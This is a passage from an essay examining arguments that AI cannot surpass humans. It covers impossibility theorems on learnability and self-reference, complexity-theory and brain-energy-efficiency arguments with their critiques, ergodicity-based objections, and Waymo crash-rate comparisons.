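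Another possible repair is to look for a hard problem within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can learn the rule from examples. Cryptographic hash functions, which turn a message into a short code that is very hard to reverse, may be such algorithms. If some people compute such functions, part of their behaviour cannot be learned from examples.

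Guerzhoy has several doubts about this repair. People have small working memories and would need pen and paper for such a calculation, and learning becomes easier if the training data include what they write down. The data might also include code for the algorithm. If the engineer hides all this, the task may become impossible to learn for an uninteresting reason. For example, no learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad, a random key used only once, but no other person could either. For the repair to work, the unlearnable part of human behaviour would have to be interesting in itself.

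Van Rooij and colleagues also describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. Guerzhoy objects that her task is easier in some respects but may be harder in another, because it requires success on distributions that have nothing to do with people. He concludes that whether human behaviour is learnable remains an open question.

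Children learn to behave like people within a few years, from a limited number of examples. Dr. Ingenia can use any method, including one that copies whatever a newborn's brain contributes to learning. The comparison isn't exact, because children also ask questions and get corrections, while the formal problem provides only samples. Still, anyone who thinks human behaviour is intractable to learn has to explain how children learn it.

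In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) makes a similar argument about evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened or P equals NP, and he finds the second easier to believe. This doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem itself, because evolution didn't learn from recorded human behaviour. But it does challenge the wider claim in the original paper's abstract that creating systems with human-level cognition is intractable.

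### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy, of Google Research, and Sharan, of the University of Southern California, avoid having to describe human behaviour by defining a few terms strictly and proving that three properties can't occur together. In their paper, an AI system is anything that takes an instance of a task and either answers it or abstains, for example by outputting "don't know".

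- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people *trust* the system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- The system is *human-level* if, for every instance that a person can solve with a proof, it has some chance above zero of solving that instance too.

The theorem is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. Accuracy is a fact about the system, while trust is an assumption people make about it, so a system can have either without the other.

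The idea behind the proof is older than computers. Suppose Anna never says anything false. She then can't assert the sentence "Anna will never assert this sentence", because asserting it would make it false. The sentence is therefore true, and her colleagues can say so if they trust her, even though she can't.

Panigrahy and Sharan replace the sentence with a program and Anna with an AI system, A, that checks programs. A program is *well-behaved* if it eventually stops on every input. For each program, A outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The special program, G, takes two inputs, a program P and a trace T. A trace is a step-by-step record of a run of A. G works as follows:

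1. Check whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and reaching the verdict "well-behaved". If not, stop.
2. Check whether P accepts inputs that consist of a program and a trace. If not, stop.
3. Run P on the input (P, T), and then output something different from P's output.

*If A is accurate, G is well-behaved.* The checks in steps 1 and 2 always finish, because T is a finite record. G reaches step 3 only if A has declared P well-behaved. Since A is accurate, P stops on every input, including (P, T), so step 3 also finishes.

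*If A is accurate, it never declares G well-behaved.* If it did, there would be a record of that run, T*. When G runs on the input (G, T*), both checks succeed, so G has to run G on (G, T*) and then output something different from the result. G can't do this, because its output would have to differ from itself. Instead, it would keep starting new copies of itself and never stop. A's verdict would then be false, so A wouldn't be accurate.

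*People who trust A can solve the problem.* They assume that A is accurate, so they can follow the short proof that G is well-behaved. A can never reach that verdict, so it is not human-level.

The proof doesn't depend on how A works, so it covers language models and any other system that runs as a program. It also covers systems that make random choices, because if such a system has even a tiny chance of giving the verdict "well-behaved", a suitable trace exists.

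### Time limits, harmful programs and calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result in several ways, and the version most relevant to limited resources sets a time limit of T steps. A program runs A to determine whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If A outputs "no", the program halts at once, and otherwise it loops forever. If A output "no" too early, the program would halt before the limit, and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore has to abstain or use almost T steps. Someone who trusts A can see that the program won't halt in time, because it halts only after A outputs "no", and an accurate A outputs "no" only if the program won't halt within T steps. This argument fits in a paragraph even when T is a trillion, although A would need nearly a trillion steps to answer.

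They convert this into a problem of finding a path through a network. Each point is a state of the program, each arrow is one step, and the question is whether the arrows lead from the start to a halting state. Without a time limit, a similar conversion gives a planning problem that has no solution, a fact that A can't establish but people who trust A can.

A further version concerns a program, A, that checks whether programs ever do something harmful. A programmer could write a program that runs A on its own code, then behaves harmfully if A outputs "harmless" and harmlessly otherwise. An accurate A can't output "harmless", so the program is harmless. People who trust A to be accurate can work this out. The result requires that A always finishes and does nothing harmful while it runs. Under similar conditions, it holds for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and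 others lack.

The most important extension relaxes the requirement of perfect accuracy. A *calibrated* system can express uncertainty, as long as its probabilities roughly match the facts. If A outputs "halts" with a probability p above zero, the program's real chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p, and the same rule applies to "does not halt".

Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that estimates p by running A on itself many times and comparing A's answers with tosses of a fair coin. The program loops forever if p appears to be above one half and halts if p appears to be below it. If p is exactly one half, the comparison usually goes on forever.

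| A's probability p of outputting "halts" | Program's real chance of halting | Range in which a calibrated A needs that chance to be |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 1% | Above 25% |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 10% | 25% to 75% |
| Above 0 but below 0.5 | At least 99% | Below 75% |
| 0 | At least 99% | No requirement |

Only the last row is possible for a calibrated system, so A never outputs "halts" for a program that halts at least 99% of the time. The paper concludes that A has to abstain every time, although its definition of calibration would also allow an occasional "does not halt". Either way, people who trust the calibration can prove something that A can't output. The definition covers every program anyone could write, so the theorem doesn't apply to a system that judges even one of them badly.

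### Who else can solve the problem?

A system falls short of human level in this sense if it fails to solve even one instance. Panigrahy and Sharan defend this standard with an example from chess, arguing that a system would lack some part of human cognition if it struggled with positions that most players can solve provably and without much difficulty. But G is constructed from the code of the system that has to solve it, unlike ordinary chess positions.

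The paper acknowledges that its result concerns the worst case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. It also suggests, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might run into self-reference in practice. A company could well use an AI to check software that calls the same AI, but the theorem would matter there only if the software also did the opposite of whatever the AI predicted.

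A machine can also carry out this proof if it assumes that A is accurate. Suppose an engineer builds a second machine, B, and gives it that assumption. B can go through the same short proof and output that G is well-behaved. B has a program of its own that it can't certify, but a third machine that trusts B can certify it. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that upgrading A to solve its old problem leaves the upgraded system with a new one. This is correct, but another machine can solve each new problem too. The theorem shows a difference between what a system can certify and what those who trust it can certify, whether they are people or machines.

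People face the same kind of problem if a program could carry out their reasoning. Someone could then write a version of G for Anna. If Anna is accurate, she can't certify it, but colleagues who trust her can, so by the paper's definition she isn't human-level either. Real people aren't accurate, but then the comparison is between people who sometimes make mistakes and a machine that isn't allowed any. A machine that erred once in a trillion answers would be far more reliable than any person, and the theorem about accurate systems wouldn't limit it.

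The people's advantage comes from an extra assumption, that A is accurate. A could output, in some other format, "if I am accurate, then G is well-behaved", and even give the proof, but it can't safely drop the condition. People who trust A do drop it, and their conclusion may be false if that trust is mistaken. For example, if A wrongly declares some endless program well-behaved, G may run that program and never stop.

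### The Lucas-Penrose argument

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove some true statements. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that people can see that such a statement is true, although the system can't prove it. They concluded that people have mathematical insight that no computer could have.

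The main objection is that people know the statement is true only if they know the system is consistent. If the system fully describes a person's own reasoning, that person would need to know that their reasoning is free of contradictions. Nobody can be certain of that, and people often contradict themselves.

Panigrahy and Sharan say that they aren't trying to separate people from all machines, and they acknowledge that human reasoning has limited resources and makes errors. Their theorem *assumes* that people trust the system, whereas Lucas and Penrose needed people to *know* that it is sound. This makes their result much more secure than the Lucas-Penrose argument, but it also means that the result can't support the same conclusion. Penrose suggested that human thought may go beyond what a standard computer can do. If he is right, people might escape the limits that Gödel's theorem places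 on machines, but Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem provides no evidence for this.

### Does hardness favour people?

Both theorems belong to a wider family of arguments that use the difficulty of problems to predict the limits of AI. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern sets out a general version. According to this argument, most tasks an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve them only at small sizes. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gain little from doing so.

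Part of this argument is sound. If a method takes 2^n steps, a machine a million times faster can only handle inputs about 20 units larger, because 2^20 is about a million. The writer Ramez Naam used similar reasoning about AI that designs better AI. If the effort of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could only produce a mind √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

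Gwern answers that hardness theorems usually concern exact solutions to the worst instances, which agents rarely need. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but researchers have found the exact shortest route for a problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 places that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, and routes like that are good enough for companies that plan deliveries. Modern programs also solve SAT problems with millions of conditions.

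An agent can also change the task. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor. A self-driving car may see less well than a human driver, but it can carry laser sensors.

Worst cases do matter when someone is looking for them. Quicksort, a common method for sorting lists, is usually very fast, but an attacker can supply a list that makes it slow. Hardness results for image classifiers that have to resist an opponent are therefore more relevant to robustness than the difficulty of planning the perfect delivery route. Cryptography is another exception, because its designers choose problems that are hard in nearly every instance, but secure codes stop people as well as machines. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes a world in which AI and other advances have brought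 most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes have stayed secure.

Gwern's more basic point is that complexity theory describes how the time or memory a method needs grows with the size of the problem. By design, it leaves out constant factors, such as the speed of the hardware and the quality of the code. Two agents can therefore face the same growth in difficulty and still differ enormously in what they can do. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson, who says that P ≠ NP would limit all digital computation and plausibly brains too. Aaronson adds that to defeat people, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Chess and Go are computationally hard in the same sense, and machines beat people at both.

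Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, considers complexity theory a better basis for thinking about AI's limits than intuitions about intelligence. Complexity theory may well be a good guide to what no machine can do. But showing that machines can't do better than people would require a hard problem that people can solve and machines can't, and neither theorem provides one.

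Gwern also argues that a powerful AI could use more computing power, since a company can run millions of processors. This is a good answer to the impossibility version of the claim, but not to the equal-resources version. With equal resources, the outcome depends on constant factors, which could favour either side. Complexity theory leaves these out, so it can't show whether a brain or a machine gets more work out of the same energy.

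## The argument that the brain is close to the physical limit of efficiency

Complexity theory leaves out constant factors, but physics limits some of them, because a machine can do only a limited amount of computing per joule of energy. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and AI hardware, argues that the brain is close to the practical limit. If he is right, there is a physical reason for machines to stop near the human level, which the no-free-lunch and hardness theorems don't provide.

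Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is close to the physical limit of efficiency. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is "something like half a million times less efficient" than thermodynamics allows, which would leave an AI plenty of room for improvement, but Cannell thinks most of that room doesn't exist. He used the argument again in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), where "foom" is slang for an intelligence explosion that takes only hours or days.

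### Landauer's limit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information has a minimum cost in energy. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possible state where there were two. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the machine has to make up for the loss by releasing heat into its surroundings. The minimum is:

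E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts uses 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^−21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits a second.

On its own, this limit is very loose. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between its neurons, perform about 10^14 operations a second, so the limit allows about 70 million erasures per operation. If each operation needed only one erasure, the brain would be about 70 million times less efficient than the physical limit.

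### From erased bits to a brain

Cannell closes most of this gap by arguing that useful operations need far more energy than one minimal erasure, partly because they must be reliable. A switch working at 0.02 electronvolts, roughly Landauer's limit, is wrong 49% of the time because random thermal motion disturbs it. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts, the error rate falls to 1%. For high reliability, Cannell assumes about 1 electronvolt, roughly 50 times the minimum.

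A synapse also does more than flip a bit, because it multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. It does this using physical quantities such as the number of ions that cross a membrane, and small numbers of ions are noisy. Cannell estimates that multiplying with 8-bit precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels, takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each. For all the brain's synapses, that comes to 0.1 to 1 watt.

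For the brain's wiring, Cannell treats a wire or nerve fibre as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses one bit's worth of energy to pass the signal on. Sending a bit one millimetre would then take about 10^−13 joules, close to the figure for real chips. At ten bits a second, a billion metres of nerve fibre would need about 1 watt.

These energy requirements add up to one or two watts, and Cannell assumes the brain uses ten. He concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the energy limit for its size. He also attributes the brain's slowness to energy limits. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while chips switch about a billion times. A brain-like machine running a million times faster would need 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts, and if it were as small as a brain, it would get hotter than the surface of the Sun.

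Cannell's case about learning is looser. A person takes in about 10 billion words or moments in a lifetime, at five a second for 64 years. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, and Cannell estimated that later models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. The program AlphaZero overtook people at the board game Go only after training on far more games than any expert plays in a lifetime, as he writes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. This is evidence that the learning systems of the time used data less efficiently than brains, at least in language and Go. But there is no equivalent of Landauer's limit for learning from data, and these comparisons aren't evidence that nothing could learn more efficiently than a brain.

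### Which assumptions do critics dispute?

The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil disputes all three energy requirements in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). Storing a bit more reliably takes more energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to turn into heat. Multiplication can be done digitally, and for two 8-bit numbers this requires at most 16 erasures, or about 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

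Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, as brains do. Machines that recover the energy may never be practical at room temperature, and he says hardly anyone is working on them. He agreed that he should have specified "conventional computation" more consistently. His argument therefore can't support the impossibility version of the claim, which isn't limited to conventional machines. DaemonicSigil points out that new inventions could overturn a judgement that superconducting or optical wiring is impractical, but probably not a law of thermodynamics.

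The estimate for wiring is doubtful even for ordinary wires. Steven Byrnes, a physicist, explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that chips lose so much energy in their wires because they use the same voltage for wires and switches. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire would stand out clearly from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use several hundred thousand times more energy than necessary. Byrnes describes several ways to avoid this, such as a tiny voltage converter at each transistor, but he doesn't expect chipmakers to adopt them soon.

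A commenter called spxtr found a counterexample to Cannell's lower bound for wires in a catalogue. A 100-metre coaxial cable that receives 1 watt of signal power loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry about 160 billion bits a second. It therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules), while Cannell's bound was about 10. The cable is too thick for a chip or a skull, but a true physical minimum for wires would apply to it too. spxtr's calculation was part of a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023). Gietelink Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) he called himself "much more skeptical" and said the model of wires as chains of segments was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's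 points about design trade-offs sensible.

Yudkowsky objected in the contest's comments that a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to transmit one spike, and that thousands of ions then flow through the membrane before the cell pumps them out again. He couldn't see how this process could be anywhere near the limit. Cannell answered that each spike involves reading a stored value, multiplying by it and updating it, all with several bits of precision, and that analog precision takes many particles. So the dispute is partly about how much useful work a synapse does. The ions aren't wasted if the brain needs several bits of precision, but most of them are if it could think equally well with one.

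### Larger energy budgets

Even if Cannell is right about all of this, a limit on computing per joule doesn't limit how many joules an AI can use. Oliver Habryka (habryka) made this objection to *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, commenting that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, asked why energy should be the measure that matters, and recalled Vaniver's comparison that birds may fly further than jets per calorie, but jets fly faster and carry passengers.

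AI developers already use far more power than a brain does. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates the power of individual sites. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate the power of the largest single training run. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate for all AI data centers and its 2030 forecast with the research institute EPRI.

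| Use | Power | Equivalent number of 20-watt brains |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, August 2026 | over 100 MW | over 5 million |
| Largest AI data center, November 2026 | 1,037 MW | 52 million |
| Largest training run, 2030 (forecast) | 4–16 GW | 200–800 million |
| All AI data centers, late 2025 | about 30 GW | 1.5 billion |

A 100-day training run at 100 megawatts would use as much energy as 46,000 brains use in 30 years. Cost isn't much of an obstacle either. Byrnes argued in the contest's comments that even if a machine needed 1,000 times a brain's power to match a person, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much power, 20 kilowatts, would cost $2 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, but pointed out that all the world's power would support only about 250 million such machines, and that the supply of chips would run out much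 sooner. These limits on the number of machines don't stop any one of them from surpassing people.

More power doesn't automatically make a single mind faster. According to *Brain Efficiency*, a chip from 2021 could perform a brain's operations but had less than a thousandth of the memory. A brain-sized network would therefore need about 1,000 chips, which could run 1,000 copies of it at roughly brain speed. Copies could improve robustness by checking each other's work, though copies of the same network would miss many of the same errors.

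Cannell rejects the view that AI can't reach extreme superhuman levels because people are already near the ceiling. When a critic attributed it to him, he answered, "I certainly don't believe that". In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he expects AI systems to use enormous resources to think much faster than people and to keep accumulating knowledge indefinitely. He also describes the human brain as a standard primate brain that evolution scaled up and trained for longer, with language and culture adding the rest. If scaling up an efficient design helped produce human intelligence, the brain's efficiency is a poor reason to expect a ceiling, whatever the budget.

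### Parity on equal energy

The equal-resources version of the claim is more plausible, because current chips probably do less brain-like work per joule than brains. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second per watt for Nvidia's H100 chip and 2.1 × 10^12 for Meta's MTIA. If the trend in its title has continued, the best chips now reach about 4 × 10^12. Cannell's 10^14 synaptic operations on 10 watts come to 10^13 per watt, but he thinks a chip might need 100 times as many ordinary operations to do the same work. By his figures, the brain is ahead by a factor of 2 to 250. Data centers are further behind because chips use only about 40% of their power, with the rest going to cooling and other equipment.

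The gap is shrinking. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power doubles every ten, which implies about 43% more computing per watt each year. Cannell cited an estimate that conventional chips could become only about three times as energy-efficient as those of 2021. At 40% a year, chips would pass that limit in under three and a half years, although some of the improvement may come from circuits designed specifically for AI rather than from better transistors.

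Even if brains always performed more operations per joule than computers, they would not necessarily be more capable, because efficient hardware can run inefficient algorithms. Cannell explicitly leaves the efficiency of learned methods out of *Brain Efficiency*, and he accepts that brains are probably inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. A person who takes 30 seconds to multiply 317 by 913 uses about 600 joules, enough for an H100 to perform over 800 trillion operations. For general intelligence, he argues that evolution explored the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and that engineers have now arrived at the same solution, neural networks. This argument, which he calls "softer and less quantitative", makes a sudden discovery of something vastly better less likely, but it doesn't show that brains use the best possible algorithm.

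Differences between people suggest that ability can vary a lot at the same power. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* asked why software couldn't extend whatever advantage Einstein's brain had over an average one, since Einstein's didn't need more computing power. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences, and that ability seems to level off at the top. Of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, none appears to have been ten times as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. But they all had brains of the same basic design, so the plateau may be a limit of that design. And if even part of the difference between an average scientist and Einstein is real, the typical brain is well below what 20 watts can achieve.

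Evolution also worked under constraints that engineers can avoid. Byrnes mentions that people had to carry their brains around the savannah and cool them with blood only slightly cooler than they were, whereas an artificial brain could be much larger and use coolant at 1°C. A brain also has to grow from a single cell and run on food. Even if the brain is close to the best possible design under these constraints, a much better 20-watt design may be possible without them.

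For some tasks, machines may already use less energy than people. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A brain uses that much in less than two minutes, and many such answers would take a person longer to write. The comparison favors the chatbot, because the energy used to develop it is divided among millions of users and its answer may be worse than a person's. AI agents also use substantially more energy than chatbots. A fairer test would compare the energy that people and AI systems use on the same task, such as a game from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

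The argument still supports a narrow claim, that conventional machines may never do much more brain-like computing per joule than brains do. This matters most for robots, which have to carry their energy supply, and Cannell expects robotics to lag partly for that reason. A distant data center can do most of a robot's computing, but then the robot depends on a radio link, and a robust machine has to withstand changes in conditions such as losing the signal.

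## Changing environments: an impossibility argument and driverless cars

More energy doesn't help a machine whose training prepared it for the wrong conditions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that every machine that has to cope with human life is permanently in this position. Their argument doesn't depend on hardware or energy, so if they are right, it supports the impossibility version of the claim. Driverless cars partly test the argument, because they work on city streets that nobody fully controls and that keep changing.

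### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is *ergodic* if following one history of it for long enough gives the same average as looking across all its possible histories. One person who rolls a die 6,000 times gets an average close to 3.5, and so do 6,000 people who roll once each. In symbols, a process is ergodic with respect to a quantity X if:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T grows without limit

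The left side is the average of X along a single history of length T, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. The process is non-ergodic if these averages differ, or if the average along a single history never converges.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their money, a decline of about 5% a round, because √0.9 is about 0.949.

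If everyone starts with $100, the four equally likely results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money, and almost everyone else is ruined.

### From non-ergodic life to impossible machines

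Machine learning assumes that the distribution of data doesn't change. Landgrebe and Smith hold that this assumption always fails for human life, because people and their surroundings are complex systems. The parts of such a system keep changing one another, its behaviour depends on context, and even its set of possible states isn't stable. In a conversation, for example, each remark can change what the speakers want. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample the behaviour human intelligence produces, so distribution shift is unavoidable and nobody can guarantee that a machine will perform well. They don't think developers can write down the right equations instead of relying on samples, because mathematics can model complex systems only partially and for limited purposes.

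A learner that records a few hundred rounds of the gamble will find the two multipliers and their probabilities, and can then calculate both averages, so the gamble doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to learn. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple case doesn't generalize to real complex systems. If so, the difficulty comes from a lack of recurring patterns rather than from non-ergodicity itself, and they would have to show that human life has too few patterns for a machine to learn.

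Yudkowsky's biased coin is another example. Suppose a mint makes coins with every possible bias. The average share of heads across all coins is one half, but each coin settles on its own share, so the process is non-ergodic. A system using Laplace's rule can still learn to predict any one of these coins well. Distribution shift can also occur in a very regular process. A system that learned about roads only in July faces a shift in January, even though the seasons repeat every year.

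A system can still succeed without a guarantee. A nurse who moves to a hospital in another country has no statistical guarantee that her experience will carry over, but much of it does. People also learn from the past, and their future differs from it just as much as a machine's does. If that difference alone made competent behaviour impossible, people would be incapable of it too.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. But people rarely respond without any preparation. Someone who meets a flooded road for the first time already knows about water, cars and danger. People may still cope better than machines with unfamiliar situations, but that has to be tested by measurement, because the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish it.

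### Universal approximation and computable brains

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith appeals to the *universal approximation theorem*. Take any continuous function f, any closed and bounded range of inputs K, and any margin ε above zero. The theorem guarantees that some neural network g satisfies:

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K

The network needs only one layer of units between its input and output, as long as the layer has enough units and their response isn't a polynomial. For example, if f is the temperature in a garden during one day, some network matches it to within a hundredth of a degree at every moment. If intelligent behaviour is also a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network could represent it too.

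Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks can represent such functions, but they point out that the theorem doesn't show that training on finite data will find the right network. The theorem also covers only a fixed function on a bounded range, while living things face open and changing conditions. A network that matches today's temperature may be badly wrong tomorrow. Finally, they doubt that human behaviour is a stable function at all.

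They are right that the theorem doesn't establish that AGI is possible. But their doubt about a stable function is less persuasive, because behaviour that changes with circumstances can still be a fixed function of a longer history. A person's answer to "How are you?" varies from day to day, but it depends on what has happened to them. A language model's answer to a question likewise depends on the text before it. Such a function is harder to learn, so it remains unclear whether training can find it.

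Another objection is that a computer could simulate the brain, since the brain is a physical system and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle holds that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles and of the brain's surroundings, which nobody can measure in full. They say even a perfect simulation would produce only one possible history and couldn't forecast an open environment.

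The difficulty of measurement is a strong reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle. The argument from forecasting is weaker, because a real brain also follows only one history and can't forecast its environment reliably. A simulation with the same shortcomings would still match a person.

### Rapaport's reply

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, answered earlier versions of the argument in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022). He objects that they move from "is not" to "cannot". Even if no known mathematical method can handle human language, it doesn't follow that no method ever will. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, physicists could have concluded in the same way that no method would ever handle the motion of the planets. Smith had compared hopes for new methods to a belief in perpetual motion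 machines. Rapaport replies that independent arguments rule out perpetual motion, while the two sides dispute whether any such argument exists against AI.

Rapaport also asks what lets people and other animals overcome the limits that supposedly stop machines. Landgrebe and Smith's 2026 paper describes this ability but doesn't explain how the brain achieves it. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they can't appeal to anything beyond physics. Evolution produced brains without a mathematical model of a brain, which suggests that trial and selection can sometimes work without one. They doubt that computer optimization can do the same, but their main reason is the disputed claim that past data can't prepare a machine for human life.

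Rapaport also replies that a machine may not need to model a complex system to think, because there could be kinds of intelligence that work differently from the human kind. This is especially relevant to robustness, since a machine can cope with a situation in a different way than a person would.

His reply is strongest against the claim of impossibility in principle. He grants that people may never solve the problems in practice, because human ingenuity, time and funding are limited, and Landgrebe and Smith now describe the necessary models as unobtainable "in practice". Whether they are right depends on evidence. They argue that benchmarks are poor evidence of general intelligence, but acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't show it to be impossible.

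They do expect machines to fail on constantly renewed data that nobody can train on in advance. They also argue that machines can't acquire practical intelligence, which works unconsciously, because suitable training data could never exist. Driving is relevant to both predictions because traffic produces new combinations of people, vehicles and weather every day, and experienced drivers do much of their driving without conscious thought.

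### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which Alphabet owns, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars are at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, meaning the system does all the driving, but only under specified conditions. Waymo publishes its mileage and a comparison with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

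Over that distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. These percentages correspond to about 183 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. Treating the human figures as exact, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. (Such an interval shows how much a result could vary by chance, but it doesn't allow for a badly chosen baseline.)

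The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 7 involving pedestrians, against 93. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 against an expected 169. There were 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, but this difference is not statistically significant.

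Waymo's researchers also published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers at 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types examined was significantly more common than with human drivers.

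A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides a check from outside the company. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by people in the same urban areas. The table shows the results for crashes serious enough that someone would probably report them to the police.

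| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 39% (26–59%) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 23% (12–45%) |
| Only one vehicle | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 15% (6–40%) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
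| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |

The overall rate was 68% lower than for people. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on only two Waymo crashes, and the figure for cyclists on three. In Waymo's larger data set, its cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

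A low crash rate could partly reflect other drivers' ability to avoid a cautious car, but the types of crash suggest that the cars themselves drive differently. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types for all American operators of automated cars with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them (a ratio of 0.121, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the two are equally common.

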